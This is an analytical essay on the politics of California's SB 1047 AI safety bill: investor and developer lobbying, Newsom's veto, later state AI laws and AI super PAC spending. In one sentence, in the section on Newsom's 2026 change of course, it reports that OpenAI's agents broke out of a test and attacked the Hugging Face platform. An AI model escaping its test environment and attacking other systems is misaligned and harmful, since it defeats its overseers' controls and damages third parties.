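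The investors' campaign may still have helped Anthropic get the amendments it wanted. By late July, Google, Meta, a16z and more than a hundred founders opposed the bill, so Wiener had good reason to want at least one large developer to say it was workable. With less opposition, he could have conceded less to Anthropic. This is a guess about his reasoning, but if it is right, the campaign influenced the text mainly by increasing Anthropic's bargaining power.

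It is also unclear how many of the changes the Appropriations Committee insisted on. Calvin called them "author amendments", but the committee could have blocked the bill by holding it on its suspense file, and Anthropic had addressed its letter to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quoted Wicks as wanting "some of those guardrails" without stifling innovation.

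### Why the investors still wanted a veto

The investors still opposed the bill after the August amendments. The National Venture Capital Association's *Request for Veto* (2024) and Garry Tan's letter both followed in September. a16z and YC do not seem to have published a detailed response to the amended text, so their reasons have to be inferred mainly from their earlier statements.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) still opposed the amended bill, mainly on principle, because it regulated developers and not only the people who misused their models. The firm's constitutional argument also still applied, as did its objection that the bill was not limited to companies doing business in California.

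The $10 million threshold also did little to help open-weight developers. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer remained responsible for any version that someone else fine-tuned for less than that amount. Raising the threshold therefore freed more startups from the bill's duties but left companies such as Meta responsible for more of what those startups did. Founders who wanted both an exemption and a steady supply of free models from Meta had partly conflicting goals.

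Wiener also gave open-weight developers some relief with a clause that would hold them responsible only for harm their model had caused or "materially enabled". A developer could defend itself by showing that the attacker could have done the same harm without its model. The clause would not have satisfied anyone who thought a developer's responsibility should end at publication.

A week before the amendments, Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix." Meta declined to comment on the amended version.

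### Whether the amendments left a symbolic bill

Some people thought Wiener had given away too much. Zvi called the bill "severely weakened" in June, before the August amendments limited the Attorney General's power to fine developers. Wiener told KQED in August that he was "not interested in passing a symbolic bill" and would refuse amendments that made it weak.

Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford institute that Li co-directed, opposed the bill and thought Wiener had changed too little. He said the August amendments were "more about optics than substance", and thought they had appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" while doing little for universities and open-source developers.

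The best argument that the bill had become symbolic is that negligence law already expects developers to take reasonable care, so a duty to do so adds less than a duty to give assurance. The Attorney General would also usually have had to wait for harm, or something close to it, before fining anyone.

The amended bill required developers to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report incidents within three days, none of which negligence law required. These duties applied whether or not anything had gone wrong, and a developer that ignored them would have found it harder to convince a court that it had been careful. The August amendments weakened the bill by shifting its focus from punishing bad practice early to exposing it, but the bill was still far more than symbolic.

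## Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 20 days after it reached his desk. In his veto message he agreed with the investors on some points, contradicted them on others, and did not mention several of their loudest complaints. He had been warning against overregulating AI since May, before a16z appealed to its podcast listeners and YC wrote its letter. All the bill's opponents wanted a veto, so the decision alone can't show which of them persuaded him, or whether he needed persuading. His stated reasons, his record and the timing are more useful evidence.

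### What he said while the bill was pending

In May 2024, the month SB 1047 passed the Senate, Newsom spoke at a symposium on generative AI that he had requested. Lookout reported that he thought it important to respond when people in the AI industry called for regulation, but that he did not want to overregulate an industry so important to California. His office had received CalChamber's objections in March, but the investors had barely begun to campaign when he spoke.

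Newsom made his clearest remarks on 17 September. Government Technology reported that he appeared that day with Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and signed several narrower AI bills, which he called "surgical". He also spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, where its chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed him on stage. Benioff is a close friend and, the Los Angeles Times noted, godfather to Newsom's oldest child.

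Newsom said SB 1047 could have an "outsized impact" and a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and added, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He also told Benioff that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly hurt the state's competitiveness.

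Newsom's remark about open source was close to the investors' argument, but he could have picked up the concern from Meta, Mozilla, Li, Lofgren or almost any other critic of the bill.

### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* with the AI industry's importance to California, which was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same figure that day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), arguing that a veto in the industry's home state was a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

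Newsom's main objection was that the bill used computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom had a point about small models. A model trained only on biological data might help someone design a pathogen even if training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations. The $100 million cost test would have exempted any new model that cost less to train, however dangerous. But this is an argument for a wider bill. A law that covers some dangerous models protects people better than no law, unless it makes the public complacent about the rest.

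Newsom faulted SB 1047 for covering only expensive models, a limit Wiener had added partly to reassure startups. YC's founders had also called the computing threshold a poor measure, but they did not want the law to cover smaller models. The investors would have strongly opposed a bill that met Newsom's objection.

In the same passage, Newsom warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The investors and almost every other opponent agreed with him on this. This objection is hard to reconcile with his first, because rules for small models would burden many more innovators than SB 1047 would have.

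Newsom complained that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

This reason is the closest to the investors' position. Midha wanted the law to regulate uses rather than models, and NVCA had asked for a focus on "specific high-risk applications". Regulating uses makes sense for harms that depend on the setting, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan decision, but less sense for bioweapons, because a general chatbot that helps students with homework can also answer a terrorist's laboratory questions.

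Newsom also overstated the burden. The bill put its main duties on a developer once for each covered model, and a company that used the model to summarize email had none of them. In the line-by-line commentary *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi objected that those duties mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He didn't define the phrase, but he presumably meant studying how fast models were gaining abilities before deciding what to require. Meta, a16z and Lofgren had made similar complaints about the state of safety testing. Wiener had tried to get around that problem by letting each developer write its own protocol.

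Newsom then rejected two of the opponents' favorite arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers had to adopt safety protocols and bad actors should face severe consequences, whereas a16z had argued that existing criminal law was enough. Newsom also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. OpenAI, NVCA and Lofgren had asked for national rules instead.

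In his veto message, Newsom did not mention startups, open-weight models, the shutdown duty, liability, China or companies leaving the state. It is odd that he left out open-weight models, since he had raised them at Dreamforce 12 days earlier. The Carnegie Endowment reported that supporters argued the amendments had largely dealt with concerns about these models, and Newsom's staff may have come to agree. His staff may also have wanted reasons that did not favor one part of the industry.

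A veto message is a public justification, so even a governor who had decided for political reasons would look for more respectable ones to give. Newsom's agreement with an investor's argument is therefore weak evidence that the investor influenced him. His disagreements with the investors are slightly more informative, because he could easily have used the popular claim that the bill would crush startups but didn't.

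### The bills he signed and the working group

With the veto, the governor's office published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, though it lists 18. Most of the bills concern particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes, election advertising, copies of actors' voices and insurers' decisions about medical care.

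At least two of the AI bills Newsom signed put duties on companies that make AI systems. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and SB 942 requires makers of some generative systems to disclose where content came from and offer tools for detecting AI-generated content. The summary of AB 2013 includes no minimum size or cost. Newsom was evidently willing to regulate AI developers of any size if the duty was light.

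Newsom also signed SB 896 on the day of the veto, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with companies that train the largest models to study risks to energy systems. Newsom therefore accepted that the state should address catastrophic risk, but at the time he gave the work to officials and left developers' safety practices voluntary.

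The same announcement introduced a group of academics who would help the state develop "guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li's appointment angered the bill's supporters, because she had campaigned against it and ran a startup that a16z had invested in. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, told Politico it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of safety rules. She doubted anything meaningful would come of it.

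Li answered that it would be just as ironic to leave out the people building AI. She added that if running a startup was a conflict of interest, the largest technology companies had the same conflict and had always had the most influence. Her point about Big Tech is fair, but it does not remove her own conflict.

Newsom would have had good reason to choose her even if a16z had never funded her company, so it would be a mistake to read her appointment as a prize for the investors. She had interviewed him on stage earlier in 2024, and the announcement described the group as building on a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley that grew out of his 2023 executive order on AI. Olle was also too pessimistic. The group finished its report in June 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), and Newsom's office said that SB 53, the transparency law he signed exactly a year after the veto, built on its recommendations.

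### How the participants explained it

By October, Y Combinator's Luther Lowe was claiming some credit for the veto. Jim Wunderman, head of the Bay Area Council, a business group that had asked for the veto, gave more of the credit to Newsom. He told Politico that the governor was trying to push AI forward in California and that the bill "would have put the brakes on it". CalChamber thanked the governor and repeated its claim that the bill would have stifled innovation.

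Although a16z was the bill's most visible opponent, supporters mostly blamed the veto on the technology industry as a whole. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed it to a pressure campaign by an industry that mainly wanted to avoid liability. Transformer wrote that Newsom had "caved to pressure from Silicon Valley's elite". Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* blamed a wider group, including Conway, Hoffman and Pelosi.

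Roll Call reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", a phrase that describes Google and Meta better than venture capital firms. Nathan Calvin, the sponsors' lawyer, told Politico that supporters had been "up against an industry that's not used to substantive regulations". He also said the dispute had started as a fight within the technology world and become something larger.

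As far as anyone has reported, none of these people was in the room when Newsom decided. Lowe's employer was paying him to win fights like this one, so he had reason to claim some of the credit. The bill's supporters had reason to blame money and power, because the alternative was that Newsom disliked their bill. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year. Politico also titled their article *How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill*, according to the Center for AI Policy (2024).

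### If the investors had stayed quiet

The reasons Newsom gave in his veto message only partly resemble the arguments that were most distinctive to the investors. If their public campaign had decided the veto, the resemblance should be closer.

Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, made a better argument that the campaign mattered. She told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with "that much organized local opposition", and called him quite risk-averse. On this view, YC's letter and July event were enough to show Newsom that a veto would please many Californians who did not work for Google, and the content of the letters hardly mattered. The investors had done more than anyone else to organize that part of the opposition.

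Without the venture capitalists, Newsom would still have had veto requests from OpenAI, eight members of Congress and most of the industry's trade groups, and he would probably have vetoed the bill anyway. The veto would have been a little more awkward, since almost all the business opposition would have come from large companies and their associations.

### If nobody had called in a favor

Newsom acted to some extent like a governor vetoing a bill to please donors, who would veto it almost regardless of its text and might give reasons that fit it poorly. Wiener said it would have been helpful to hear from Newsom before the veto, according to *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (The San Francisco Standard, 2024). The computing threshold had been in the bill since February, so Newsom had seven months to ask for a different test, but he apparently never asked Wiener for one.

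The timing of Newsom's objection has an ordinary explanation, though it looks bad. Governors often stay out of a bill until they know whether it will pass and in what form. If Newsom first studied SB 1047 closely in September, he could have found a basic objection too late for anyone to address it.

Influential people also wanted Newsom to sign. Fortune reported that more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, came out for the bill in the week before the veto, and actors and producers are an important source of money for California Democrats. Labor unions, which also supported Newsom, wanted stricter AI rules generally. If he vetoed the bill to please donors, he chose the technology donors over those in Hollywood, most likely because they cared more about this bill and would have remembered his decision for longer.

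Conway's opposition and a16z's hiring of Kinney make private pressure plausible, but no published account describes either man privately asking Newsom for a veto. Even if neither did, Newsom would have known what technology donors wanted, because a16z, YC and Conway had publicly opposed the bill. Private access may have added urgency, but he could hardly have learned anything new from it.

### If the AI developers had supported the bill

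In its letter, OpenAI argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government, but Newsom rejected that argument in his veto message. The developers' specific arguments therefore persuaded him little more than the investors' did. The developers' importance to the state's economy seems to have mattered more. He opened the message with the number of leading AI companies in California, and he feared losing the state's lead in the industry.

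The federal government had also given Newsom a partial substitute for the bill. The San Francisco Standard reported that on the day the legislature finished work on SB 1047, the federal government announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the U.S. AI Safety Institute examine their models before release. Newsom cited the institute's work in his veto message. The agreements covered two companies and imposed no penalties, so they replaced little of what the bill would have required, but they made it easier to argue that the problem was being addressed.

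The developers' opposition probably mattered more to Newsom's veto than the investors' did, though this is a judgment. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had all joined Anthropic in judging the bill's benefits greater than its costs, Newsom would have found it hard to argue that SB 1047 threatened the industry, because the companies that had to comply would have disagreed. a16z and YC could still have warned about startups, but the bill mostly didn't cover them. A veto would have been much less likely in that case than if the investors had kept quiet and the developers had still objected.

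### If Pelosi and the House Democrats had stayed out

Newsom's wording is closest to Lofgren's. She and her colleagues had complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical" risks and ignored "demonstrable" ones. Newsom drew the same contrast at Dreamforce, and in his veto message he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", and Newsom used the same phrase about the technology. He also asked for "empirical evidence and science", and after the veto Lofgren said any rules should rest on "empirical data".

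"Infancy" is a cliché that CalChamber also used in its statement on the veto, so the shared wording means little. The contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risk is more specific, and Newsom's staff could easily have borrowed it from letters that members of his own party had sent him. But he did not accept one of their main points, that Congress should handle the issue.

Pelosi praised Newsom less than an hour after the veto. White and Korte describe her as close to him, so she may have known it was coming, but anyone following the bill could have written a post in that time. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, had also publicly opposed the bill.

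These Democrats probably gave Newsom political cover more than a reason to veto the bill. Overruling a legislature that his own party controlled was easier when a former speaker of the House and the senior Democrat on its science committee were asking him to. Without them, the bill's supporters could have described the veto as a Democrat siding with Meta against his party. He might have hesitated longer, but he had recently vetoed another technology bill that labor wanted.

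### Newsom's record, taxes and the presidency

Newsom vetoed AB 2286 two days before SB 1047. AB 2286 would have required a human operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, and he had vetoed a similar bill in 2023, according to Courthouse News. The campaign against SB 1047 cannot explain either of the self-driving vehicle vetoes. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom's "favorite word is 'innovation'" and that he thinks even smart regulation gets in the way of moving fast.

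In 2025 Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reported that technology companies had lobbied against the bill and threatened to leave the state. He vetoed SB 7 as well, a bill about automated systems in the workplace that technology companies also opposed, according to PYMNTS.

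| Bill | What it required | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving truck bill, 2023 | Similar to AB 2286 | Veto |
| AB 2286, 2024 | A human operator in heavy self-driving vehicles | Veto |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety protocols, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Veto |
| AB 1064, 2025 | No companion chatbots for minors unless safe | Veto |
| SB 7, 2025 | Notice to workers about automated systems | Veto |
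| AB 2013, 2024 | Disclosure of training data | Signed |
| SB 942, 2024 | Disclosure and detection of AI-generated content | Signed |
| SB 896, 2024 | State assessment of AI threats to infrastructure | Signed |

Four of the five vetoed bills could have kept a product off the market or off the road until someone was satisfied it was safe. The signed bills in the table mostly required companies or the state to disclose and study things. SB 7 is an exception, and these are bills that drew attention, not a random sample. Still, anyone who knew Newsom's record in early September would have expected him to veto SB 1047.

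Taxes help explain the record. California relies heavily on taxing its wealthiest residents, who get much of their income from technology shares. White and Korte blamed the industry's booms and busts for the state's recent swing from a huge budget windfall to a deficit. Newsom understood this link without NVCA's help, and he was still drawing it in November 2026. When asked about Nvidia's chief executive, he mentioned how the company's success had boosted state revenue (Miller, 2026, *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?*).

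Concern about tax revenue could have motivated the veto even if the bill wouldn't have been expensive for anyone. A covered developer could probably have afforded to comply, and few would have left the state over it. But a governor with a deficit has little to gain from testing that, especially if he sees each bill as part of a series that could gradually drive companies away.

Newsom's presidential prospects are a weaker explanation, because they gave him reasons both to sign and to veto. Technology donors would have resented him for signing, but a national YouGov poll that September found nearly 80 percent of voters in favor of the bill, Fortune reported. Few of those voters would have remembered a veto in 2028, while donors would have, so his prospects probably made a veto more attractive rather than prompting it.

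This limits how much the investors could have influenced the veto. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Newsom's own views made a veto 70 percent likely before anyone lobbied him. All the opponents together could then have added at most 30 percentage points. If the developers, trade groups and House Democrats had already raised the chance to 90 percent, the investors could have added at most 10. If Newsom was truly undecided, the starting figure would be lower, perhaps 40 percent, and the investors could have had more influence. But his warning in May and his vetoes of the truck bills are good reasons to start with a high figure.

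### His change of course in 2026

Newsom later revived some of what he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including a "kill switch" and outside evaluators at AI companies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Wiener said he was glad that the framework he "laid out in 2024 is still being used to guide policy in 2026", according to Jefferson Public Radio's republication of Kuang's article, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

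The recommendations came two months later and went beyond SB 1047 in places. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, order emergency shutdowns and limit AI systems' ability to design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported that Newsom wanted lawmakers to act within 30 days, before he left office.

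In a Politico interview, reposted by California Political Review as *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026), Newsom gave two reasons for considering new action. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the Trump administration was doing "absolutely nothing". Both reasons fit his 2024 veto message, in which he asked for evidence of real danger and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He had not objected to a shutdown requirement in that message, so his reversal was smaller than it looked.

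But the politics had also changed. The public was alarmed, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to outside monitoring, so Newsom, who was preparing to run for president, could now regulate AI without defying the whole industry. He would have changed course at about this time whether he meant what he wrote in 2024 or was mainly avoiding a fight with the largest AI companies.

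## What later California bills show about investors' influence

In 2024 the investors and most of the large AI companies opposed SB 1047, but some later bills divided them. a16z criticized a transparency law that the biggest developers mostly tolerated, and YC backed a competition bill that Apple and Google fought. These bills are the best available comparison for judging the investors' influence, although they differed from SB 1047 in many ways besides who opposed them.

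### SB 53

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which had dealt with whistleblowers and public computing, into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says he based the new duties on the report by Newsom's working group. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them decide what the plan contains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called this a "very light-touch approach". The table compares the September 2025 text of SB 53, which the staff analyzed, with the final text of SB 1047.

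| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers that pass 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year |
| Duty to prevent catastrophes | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None beyond following the published plan |
| Full shutdown | Required | Dropped |
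| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Dropped |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a training run costing $139 million, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from about $14 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 was stricter in one respect, because it lets the state fine a large developer for ignoring its own plan even if nobody is in danger, whereas the amended SB 1047 generally required harm or an imminent threat.

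Anthropic supported SB 53, and Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that no other major AI company did so publicly. The law resembles the plan Anthropic proposed in 2024 but omits that plan's liability after a catastrophe. It sets a 15-day reporting deadline and does not require cloud companies to check their customers, two changes that Anthropic requested in 2024 and Wiener refused.

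*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) understates OpenAI's opposition when it reports that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. OpenAI warned Newsom in a letter that the bill would duplicate federal and international rules, though its opposition was milder than in 2024.

a16z objected more openly. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead, which would create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate, as Industry Insider reported. He also wanted lawmakers to target harmful uses of AI, as Midha had. The American Innovators Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of "Little Tech", likewise complained about a patchwork and about regulating models at all (American Innovators Network's *Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law*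 (2025)).

McCune's worry about many state laws was reasonable, but SB 53 was a poor example of the danger to startups. It exempted companies earning less than $500 million a year from its main duties, even if they trained a model above the computing threshold. The same exemption would apply in the other 49 states if they copied the law.

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups for large companies, told Wiener to regulate risky models whatever the size of the company that made them. Their proposal would have required more of a startup with a covered model than the bill did, which is the opposite of what a startup would want. The groups cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer that had built powerful models, and a warning in the working group's report against thresholds based on company size. Newsom had made a similar point about small models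 in his veto message.

Wiener instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also dropped outside audits, lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee's staff wrote that he had made the cuts to address opponents' concerns but did not name the opponents. The higher revenue threshold is the change most likely to have come from startups or their investors, since it went against the trade groups' request. However, its largest beneficiaries may have been mid-sized AI companies.

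a16z lost on SB 53 while the developers were divided or quiet. This is what one would expect if the developers' opposition had mattered more than the investors' in 2024. But Newsom had commissioned the report behind the bill, and the bill no longer contained most of what the industry had fought. He might have signed it over the objections of a16z and OpenAI together.

### The BASED Act

In 2026 YC and Wiener worked on the same side on SB 1074, Wiener's BASED Act, which would have stopped large technology platforms from favoring their own products over competitors', for instance in Apple's App Store. The bill suited YC, whose case for little tech had begun with competition policy. Their cooperation also suggests that YC's quarrel with Wiener in 2024 was over SB 1047 rather than personal.

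Wiener introduced the bill on 18 March, and it failed in a Senate committee on 20 April. The Spokesman-Review's *Apple, Google crushed California bill helping smaller rivals* described an unusually heavy campaign against it. Chamber of Progress attacked the bill while Wiener was still announcing it, then ran advertisements and directed constituents' calls to legislators. Five technology trade groups opposed it, and CalChamber led the lobbying. Apple and Google also intervened in their own names, which they rarely do so early in the state legislative process.

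Legislators had heard founders warn about SB 1047 in 2024. This time they heard small businesses on both sides, so YC could not rely on them to set its case apart. Jerick Sobie, a small business owner, was one of the main witnesses against the bill. He had learned of it from the Connected Commerce Council, a group funded partly by Amazon and Google, which asked him to testify and paid his expenses. He called such funding a "necessary evil" because small firms often lack the resources to lobby.

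The bill had passed another committee the week before, but Wiener was a member of that committee. Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired the committee that rejected it, said legislators had to take account of technology as "a fundamental California industry", much as Newsom had when he vetoed SB 1047. The Spokesman-Review's account does not mention a16z, although the firm also claims to speak for little tech.

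YC's defeat shows that its founders and its alliance with Wiener were not enough to beat a determined campaign by Apple and Google. The defeat is weaker evidence of how well YC could block a bill. Blocking is easier because a bill must pass every committee and floor vote and then get the governor's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. YC had this easier task in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. CalChamber and Chamber of Progress don't win automatically either, since they also opposed SB 1047 and the legislature still passed it.

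### SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on auditing AI. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards that auditors can use. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor, so it is much weaker on this point than SB 1047.

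Gizmodo described the bills as approved by the AI industry and reported statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further than the bills by calling for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the power to block their release.

TechNet opposed SB 813 before the signing, arguing that it would add to a growing patchwork of state standards. CalChamber opposed it unless McNerney amended it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the staff analysis of 1 July, lists both organizations but not a16z, YC or NVCA. The last three had reason to like the bill, because it gave a seat on the commission to an AI business with fewer than 100 workers, but also reason to dislike it, because it added another set of state standards.

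Their absence from the list does not show that they were neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from it too, and a16z was missing from the equivalent list for SB 53, which it publicly criticized. An organization can speak to the press or call a legislator without registering a position with a committee. There is no known public statement by a16z, YC or NVCA on either auditing bill, so these bills are not a real test of the investors' influence.

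### Why three comparisons prove little

| Bill | a16z | YC | Large companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Against | Against | Mostly against | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Against | No known position | Anthropic for, OpenAI wanted federal rules, Meta not openly against | Newsom signed it |
| BASED Act, 2026 | No known position | For | Apple and Google against | It failed in committee |
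| SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | No known position | No known position | OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly for | Newsom signed them |

The investors got the result they wanted when the large companies agreed with them, and lost both times they acted without that support. On its face, this suggests that they could strengthen opposition to a bill but not make it succeed on their own.

Two losses are weak evidence about the investors' influence, since they would have lost both bills a quarter of the time if each had been decided by a coin toss. The bills also differed in substance. SB 53 was a mild safety law that a governor had helped to shape, while the BASED Act threatened the profits of two of the richest companies in the world. a16z led the opposition to SB 53 and YC led the support for the BASED Act, so neither case shows what the two firms could do together.

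Another problem is that a16z may have done less against SB 53 than against SB 1047 because the newer bill hardly affected the companies it invests in. If so, its failure to stop SB 53 doesn't show how a full campaign would have gone. A useful comparison would need another strict bill on AI models that the investors fought hard and the developers supported, and California has not had one.

### From Sacramento to Washington

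Congress could address McCune's complaint about 50 sets of rules by preempting state laws, or overriding them with a national rule. For a company that operates nationwide, one such law would be worth more than defeating another California bill, because it could also remove laws that states had already passed.

In 2025, President Trump's main tax and spending bill included a provision to stop states from enforcing AI regulations, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. After SB 53 was signed, Fortune (2025) noted that California might effectively set the standard for overseeing AI, the outcome McCune had feared.

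a16z was by then a much larger presence in Washington. Its political donations soon dwarfed the $1.8 million it had spent on federal lobbying in 2024. By May 2026 the firm had given more than $115.5 million to federal political committees in the election cycle, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, which relied on an analysis by The New York Times. In March Trump named Marc Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology.

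Much of the money had little to do with AI. Fairshake, which promotes the cryptocurrency industry, received $47.5 million, about two-fifths of the total, and Trump's own super PAC received $12 million. Federal lobbying reports, like California's, don't show how much a16z spent on a single issue such as preemption. A new group, Leading the Future, was the clearest sign of a16z's priorities on AI.

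### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a16z and its allies launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties who favor a single national approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its advertisements are mostly about issues other than AI, such as immigration and the economy.

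*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his a16z co-founder, Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. Ron Conway, who had opposed SB 1047, also donated. In national politics, the investors were therefore acting alongside a leader of one of the largest AI developers.

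Leading the Future said its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, so the larger figure presumably includes pledges or money for other parts of the network.

AI safety advocates formed a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who wanted stricter rules. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

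The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. As a New York legislator, he wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law similar to SB 53. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The $8 million was more than four times what a16z spent on all its federal lobbying in 2024.

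The money may not have caused his defeat, since his supporters had nearly twice as much. But a state legislator considering an AI bill could now expect millions of dollars in hostile advertising if he later ran for Congress. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which wants stricter regulation of technology companies, said the group had meant to "intimidate" lawmakers (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If the intimidation worked, its main effect would be to keep legislators from introducing bills, and there is no way to count those bills.

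The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Conway broke with the group in mid-October, when his spokesperson ruled out any further donations.

NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's total spending at $54 million or more. The group backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

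The success rates, 85 and 59 percent, are misleading because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The candidates who most needed help did badly. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in heavily Republican South Carolina, lost after Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her race, depending on the report.

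Winning candidates whom the network had backed did not always agree with its donors either. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats it backed, called for federal "guardrails".

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. That makes it easier for the group to block a strict federal law than for Public First to pass one. But a law preempting the states would normally also need 60 votes, and the election made those votes harder to get. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz had given $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. They also reported that Democrats won decisively, many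 of them by campaigning against the technology industry.

### Wiener's election

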